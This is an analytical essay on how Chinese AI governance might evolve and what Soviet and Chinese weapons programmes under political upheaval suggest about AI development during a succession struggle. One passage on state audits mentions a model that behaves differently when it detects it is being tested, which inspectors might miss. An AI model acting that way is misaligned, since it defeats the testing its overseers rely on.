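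AI 2027 was more accurate about the direction of Chinese policy than about its form. Beijing came to treat AI researchers as strategic assets, and state money flowed towards a leading company. But Chinese companies share their work mostly by publishing model weights and technical papers, which gives both them and American companies some of what the fictional collective would provide. The forecast could also prove early rather than wrong, since Kokotajlo and colleagues now expect AGI later than they once did.

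### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

The general secretary in AI 2027 believes he is in a race to superintelligence, but observers disagree about whether China's real leaders believe they are in one.

Those who believe in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) can point to Chinese companies' stated goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to AGI (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*), and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's main goal. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

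The argument that China is not racing to AGI rests on what its government measures and funds. Its main AI policy, AI+, aims to spread the technology through factories, hospitals and public services. A State Council plan from August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including 70 percent use of AI agents and devices in key areas by 2027, but none for reaching AGI. If Trump is right that Beijing is turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, that is also evidence against a race, since a government that expected AGI within two years would want every good chip it could get. Refusing them makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants its own suppliers.

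None of this evidence is conclusive. Companies talk about AGI to attract investors and staff, and public plans would leave out a secret programme. Trump was describing another government's motives. The national AI fund made only a small investment in DeepSeek but had wanted to invest more, so the amount may not indicate a lack of official ambition.

On balance, the leadership appears to want strong AI, wide use of it and independence from American suppliers, but doesn't appear to have committed itself to a crash programme for AGI. State investors have already put about 28 billion yuan into the second funding round of a company whose founder says AGI is his goal, and their money could bring AGI closer even if they don't share that goal. A breakthrough at DeepSeek or in the United States could also change the leadership's mind about a crash programme within weeks.

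### A branch with loose guidance

A scenario could assume that by the end of 2030 the party guides China's AI companies loosely (25 percent likely), directs them closely (60 percent) or has merged them into one state project (15 percent). These probabilities are rough guesses. In late 2026 China was somewhere between loose guidance and close direction.

Under loose guidance, the state sets goals, provides money and polices political content, but companies decide what to train and publish. Computing power stays divided among the companies, which limits the largest training runs, but China gets several independent attempts at each problem. If five companies each had a 20 percent chance of finding an important new method in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. To match that, a single merged laboratory would have to be more than three times as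 likely to succeed as any one of the five.

There would be little secrecy, and companies would keep publishing model weights to attract foreign users. Foreigners could study the models for dangerous abilities, but anyone could also remove the safeguards. Sixteen Chinese companies had announced voluntary safety commitments by early 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, but a company that fell behind would be tempted to skip the tests. If Beijing signed an agreement to limit training, it would have to make a dozen companies obey it, and it could not recall models already published.

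### A branch with close direction

The companies remain separate under close direction, but the state tells them which chips to use, approves the release of their strongest models and decides which of their staff may travel. It stays informed through a board seat at each large developer.

Progress would depend heavily on the chips. If Chinese chips ran at 60 percent of the speed of the foreign chips they replaced, a three-month training run would take five months. Delays in approving products would matter less, because companies could keep training models while they waited. The best models would stay secret, but companies could probably publish smaller or older ones, since Beijing benefits when other countries build on Chinese technology.

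Official approval would make models safer only if the officials tested for the right things. Singer and Sheehan describe audits that focus on whether a model gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. An inspector trained to check answers about Tiananmen may not notice that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The regulator would need new staff, but most qualified people would be working for the companies it supervised.

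An AI agreement would probably work best at this level of control. The state would know where the large data centres were and could order them to stop. Each company would also keep its own records of chip purchases and electricity use, which inspectors could compare.

### A branch with one state project

A merger would probably need a shock, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or proof that an American company was about to pull far ahead. Beijing would then order the main developers to hand over their best researchers and most of their chips.

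The project would first cause a delay, perhaps of several months, while engineers moved, teams rewrote incompatible software and former rivals fought over who was in charge. It could then train a much larger model than any single company could. It would overtake the separate companies if computing power were the main limit on progress, but might fall behind them if progress depended mainly on new ideas.

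If China's leading AI work were combined in a single project, the best model weights would no longer be published. American intelligence agencies would have one target instead of a dozen, but everyone else would know much less about Chinese AI. Washington might assume the worst and speed up its own work. The project's largest data centres would also be easier to sabotage or bomb if they were all in one place.

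A merger would end the race among Chinese companies, so a cautious director could pause without losing to a domestic rival. But a reckless or frightened director would face no competitor able to expose his mistakes, and engineers could report problems through only one chain of command. If their superiors suppressed a report, no other Chinese laboratory would be likely to find the problem.

Xi could halt the state project with one order, so he could easily carry out an agreement. Foreigners would find the agreement harder to check, because the same organisation would own the chips, keep the records and guard the sites. The project would also raise the stakes of a succession. If a dozen companies were developing advanced AI, a contender for the leadership might win over two or three of them, but whoever controlled the state project would have nearly all of China's advanced AI.

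## Weapons programmes during political upheaval: the Soviet Union in 1953 and China from 1966 to 1970

A struggle over the leadership in Beijing might stop China's AI laboratories or hardly affect them. Two weapons programmes that reached milestones during political upheaval give some idea of which is more likely. Stalin died in March 1953, and in June his successors arrested Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. On 12 August Soviet scientists tested their first thermonuclear device, a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched its first satellite in April 1970, during the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao turned students and workers against much of his own party.

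### Beria's arrest

Beria had run the atomic project since August 1945 as chairman of the Special Committee. The committee answered directly to Stalin and had almost unlimited powers, according to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*. The government let the main weapons laboratory, KB-11, put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates. Staff received high wages and extra food during severe shortages, and the settlement around the laboratory disappeared from published maps.

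The Soviet thermonuclear device was late well before Stalin died. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that the government first ordered a test for June 1952, then moved the date to March 1953. The first nine months of delay therefore had nothing to do with the succession. Stalin's death may have contributed to the other five months, which pushed the test to August 1953, but the designers were also having trouble with new materials. They signed the final design report on 15 June, eleven days before Beria's arrest.

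The conflict among Stalin's heirs reached the Special Committee. In late May Beria delayed one of its meetings by an hour to argue about Germany with Nikolai Bulganin, another member, and threatened to remove ministers who opposed him. Bulganin described the incident in July, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953).

On 25 June the project's managers sent Beria a detailed note about parts for the device. The next day the party leadership arrested him and abolished his committee. It replaced the committee with a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, according to Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53*, an article sympathetic to Beria. The minister was Vyacheslav Malyshev, an experienced industrial manager, and both his deputies had helped run the project under Beria. Wikipedia's *Malenkov's first government*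 dates Malyshev's appointment to 17 July, so the ministry may have had no minister for its first three weeks.

The news reached the test site while engineer David Fishman was fixing a lamp to the tower that would hold the device. A colleague telephoned and advised him to climb down before hearing it, in case he fell. According to Military Review, preparations continued at the same pace.

The managers changed sides quickly. On 3 July one of the new deputy ministers, Avraami Zavenyagin, denounced Beria before the Central Committee, complaining that Beria's German policy would have given away a large source of uranium. Another official, Shatalin, told the same meeting that the leadership had sent him to search Beria's safes for the project's papers (*Beria is Condemned*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1953). The search was apparently necessary because Beria had kept so much to himself.

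It is less clear who authorised the test. Georgy Malenkov, who had become premier in March, accused Beria of arranging it without telling the Central Committee or the government. According to Zavenyagin, whose account David Holloway relates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), officials drafted a decision for Malenkov to sign, and Beria crossed out Malenkov's name and signed it himself. The specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) has translated the first page of a draft decision on the 1953 tests, but the draft's date and number are blank, so it can't confirm the story. Malenkov was probably exaggerating, because the government had been setting dates for the test since 1950 and Bulganin, a member of the top leadership, sat on Beria's committee.

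By August the new leaders were treating the bomb as their own achievement. According to the Nuclear Museum, Malenkov announced on 8 August, four days before the test, that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. In *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, Gascoigne (1953) concluded from the same speech that Beria's fall had not changed Soviet foreign policy, which still aimed partly to reduce tension with the West.

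The device yielded about 400 kilotons, at the top of the range its designers had predicted. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* credits the physicist Herbert York with pointing out that it was much less powerful than the "superbomb" the Americans had tested in 1952.

The new government then made a bad decision. In November 1953 it ordered a more powerful bomb of the same type, which the physicist Andrei Sakharov had proposed too hastily. The physicists soon saw that it held little promise, but they had to keep working on it until July 1955, Goncharov writes. In the spring of 1954 they found a much better design, which they tested in November 1955. A more settled leadership might have asked harder questions before ordering Sakharov's bomb. But Soviet physicists had also spent years under Stalin on the Tube, a design that turned out to be impossible, so the upheaval may not have been the cause.

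### China's race with France

When the Cultural Revolution began in May 1966, Chinese physicists already knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how Yu Min and more than 50 other researchers worked out the principle in Shanghai in the autumn of 1965. That December a deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, made the new design the main goal and kept an older one as a backup. Yu later said that Liu's quick decision had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the programme.

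Even so, the upheaval caused some delay. Design work fell behind after May 1966, and the team didn't settle the final test plan until November. But it tested a reduced version of the bomb on 28 December, within the planned period, and scheduled the full bomb's test for October 1967. In January 1967 a senior scientist guessed that France would test one that year, so the team brought the date forward to 1 July and dropped the bomb on 17 June. France didn't test its own until August 1968. Zhang says the race with France also reduced the quarrels that had started among the theorists.

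Zhou Enlai, the premier, chaired the commission that directed the programme, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen supervised the work. Few of the other top leaders kept their positions. ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists eight leaders who received the plan to reschedule China's first atomic test in October 1964. By June 1967 Mao had brought down five of them, including Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping. The other three were Mao himself, Nie and Lin Biao, the defence minister.

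In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Mao and Zhou authorised the test and Nie supervised it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, although an American journalist later wrote that Red Guards, Mao's young militants, had launched the missile, perhaps without permission. Drawing on research by Mark Stokes, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, claims that China nearly lost control of its nuclear arsenal during the Cultural Revolution. If that is right, a weapons programme can meet its deadlines while the state is losing control of the weapons.

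Mao's radicals also had reasons to want the bomb. Time magazine reported that Beijing called the June 1967 test "a splendid achievement of the Great Proletarian Cultural Revolution". The radicals could take credit for the work of the physicists they had left alone, even while they persecuted scientists elsewhere.

### Where the protection failed

In March 1967 Nie proposed that the army take over the defence research institutes, and Mao agreed. But the missile ministry had split into two hostile factions, and the army couldn't keep them apart. On 8 June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a British-trained metallurgist who ran the institute for missile materials. Zhou responded by ordering a list of scientists to be given special protection. In October Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the early work on the satellite, killed himself after long persecution. By then radicals were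 attacking Nie as well.

China still launched the satellite in 1970, the year planners had chosen in 1965. The satellite was simple, and much of its rocket came from a missile already in development. More ambitious projects did worse. In 1965 planners had given themselves eight years to build four missiles, the last of which would be able to reach the United States. That missile first flew in 1971, over a reduced range, and didn't fly its full range until 1980.

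The nuclear submarine had a similar history, according to John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China's Strategic Seapower* (1994). In August 1967 Nie had the Central Military Commission send the factories a letter forbidding anyone to interrupt the work. Shipbuilders launched the first submarine in December 1970, but the navy didn't successfully fire a missile from a submarine until 1982. Technical problems and shortages of money also delayed both missiles, so it is hard to say how much of the delay politics caused.

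Less favoured work was less protected. Evan Feigenbaum, in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), contrasts the strategic weapons programmes, which had direct access to the top leaders and unusual freedom to organise their own work, with the rest of the arms industry. Outside the weapons programmes, much of Chinese science stopped publishing. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* reports that the number of publications available by subscription inside China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968. It also mentions damage to nuclear installations, though outsiders at the time had little reliable information about them.

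| Project | Stage when the upheaval began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet thermonuclear device | Almost ready | Test five months after the latest target |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | Principle known, design under way | Test about six months ahead of the 1965 plan |
| Chinese satellite | Early design, simple goal | Launch in the planned year |
| Chinese intercontinental missile | Early design | Full-range flight about eight years late |
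| Chinese submarine missile | Design not yet begun | First successful launch from a submarine in 1982 |

### What kept the work going

The table suggests that political turmoil delays a programme less if it is nearly finished. Suppose turmoil halves the pace of work for two years. A team with two months of work left would finish two months late, while a team with five years left would finish a year late, because it would do only one year's work in those two years. The intercontinental missile was delayed by far more than a year. The fighting in its ministry went on into the 1970s, but the original schedule was probably also too optimistic.

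In both countries the rivals for power wanted the weapon. The Americans had tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, so any Soviet leader needed one too. China feared both superpowers, and in 1969 a party congress told the country to prepare for major nuclear wars against them, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* says China succeeded partly because the Central Committee and the army protected the programme from Mao. That seems backwards, because Mao had complained in January 1965 that three years was too long to wait for a hydrogen bomb, and he then purged much of the Central Committee while the work continued.

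The two programmes differed in how much they needed a powerful patron. Beria's fall did no visible harm to the Soviet bomb programme, because the men who overthrew him wanted the bomb and kept his managers. In China the danger also came from below, from crowds and factions inside the institutes. Scientists there needed someone who could send soldiers to guard a building, and even Zhou couldn't always do that in time. A succession struggle confined to the Politburo would be more like Moscow in 1953, when patrons were replaceable, but a patron would matter much more if a political campaign reached the laboratories.

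Dedicated supplies probably mattered more in China, where the upheaval disrupted factories and railways, than in the Soviet Union, where the economy was working normally. Secrecy kept outsiders away from the laboratories, but it also made the programmes depend on the few people who knew about the work. Beria's successors could search the papers in his safes, but they might have had more difficulty if he had written less down.

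Both cases are also famous successes, and choosing cases this way makes weapons programmes look sturdier than they are. The delayed Chinese missiles only partly correct for this, since China did eventually finish them. A better test would include every large weapons programme under way when a leader fell, including those that a new leader cancelled. China's tests in the weeks after Mao's death in 1976 would be another success, but they came from a programme that was already more than twenty years old.

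### Private companies and imported chips

China's AI industry differs from these programmes in ways that make it partly sturdier and partly more fragile. First, companies own most of it. The Soviet leadership could take over the atomic project by abolishing one committee and appointing one minister, but a new Chinese leader would face about a dozen separate developers, several of which earn money from customers at home and abroad. A power struggle might therefore disrupt them less than it would a state project.

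No official has the job of protecting China's private AI companies the way Zhou and Nie protected the physicists. The companies' founders are also rich, which would make them easy targets for a contender who promised to take on the wealthy. Private ownership probably makes Chinese AI less vulnerable to infighting among politicians, but more vulnerable if one of them attacks the companies.

China's AI programme is more fragile than these weapons programmes were because it relies on imported chips. The Soviet Union had uranium at home and in East Germany. China had to build its bombs without Soviet help after Moscow withdrew its offer of a sample bomb in 1959, so by 1966 no foreign supplier could cut it off. An AI company also has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive, whereas a bomb needs its uranium only once. If officials were too frightened to approve purchases, or Washington tightened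 its controls because it distrusted the new leadership, a company could run its existing chips for years but would gradually fall behind. This weakness will shrink if Chinese manufacturers can replace the foreign chips.

### Engineers who can leave

Soviet weapons scientists lived in closed towns, and their Chinese counterparts could not take jobs abroad. AI engineers have skills that foreign companies would pay for at once. If a campaign like the one in which Yao Tongbin was killed began today, many of them would try to leave, and students already abroad would probably stay there. The travel approvals that Beijing introduced in 2026 would keep some engineers in the country, but those who fear arrest may not do their best work.

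On the other hand, AI depends less on any one person than China's hydrogen bomb programme did in 1965, when only a small group in the country understood how such a bomb worked. AI developers publish many of their methods, and several Chinese companies can train advanced models, so a company that lost its chief scientist could hire from a rival or learn from published papers. Staff mobility therefore makes AI more fragile in a long or violent upheaval but matters little in a short one.

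### A race without a last test

The Soviet and Chinese physicists knew what they had to build, and a successful test would prove they had built it. AI development has no such endpoint, because developers release one model and start on the next. A single training run is like the Soviet device in the summer of 1953, because the chips, data and staff are already in place and stopping would waste them. The AI industry as a whole is more like the work on the intercontinental missile, since most of what it has to do always lies ahead.

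In the 2029 succession branch, a two-year struggle delays Chinese developers by several months, which would matter a great deal in a race where the leader is only a few months ahead. The Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes therefore make AI development look more resilient to a long struggle than it would be.

The Soviet and Chinese cases may also make momentum look less dangerous than it would be with AI. In both countries the work continued largely because nobody had to decide again to continue it. A training run that had begun to look dangerous would continue for the same reason. An engineer who wanted to stop it would need an order from someone with authority, and in a succession crisis officials might be afraid to give one. The Soviet physicists spent twenty months under an order to develop a bomb they didn't believe in, but that bomb couldn't act on its own while they waited for permission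 to stop.

### A weapon for the struggle itself

A hydrogen bomb was of little use in the Soviet leaders' struggle for power. Malenkov could claim credit for one, but he couldn't use it to find out which of his colleagues were plotting against him, so the leaders could leave the physicists to their work. A contender in Beijing could use AI to watch his rivals, which would give him a reason to seize AI systems during a power struggle.

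A power struggle could speed up or slow down AI development. Contenders might give friendly developers more money and electricity, but they might also divert chips from research to surveillance, or raid a company that was helping a rival. Xi's purge has already reached former heads of state-owned missile and nuclear companies, and a contender might treat AI executives the same way if he suspected them of working for a rival.

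The effect on control is easier to predict. In 1953 nobody needed to capture KB-11 to win power, so Malyshev could take over the whole project with its managers and scientists in place. If each contender for power in Beijing had his own AI company, the winner might have to seize his rivals' companies by force, and the rivals would have a strong reason to copy their models before losing them.
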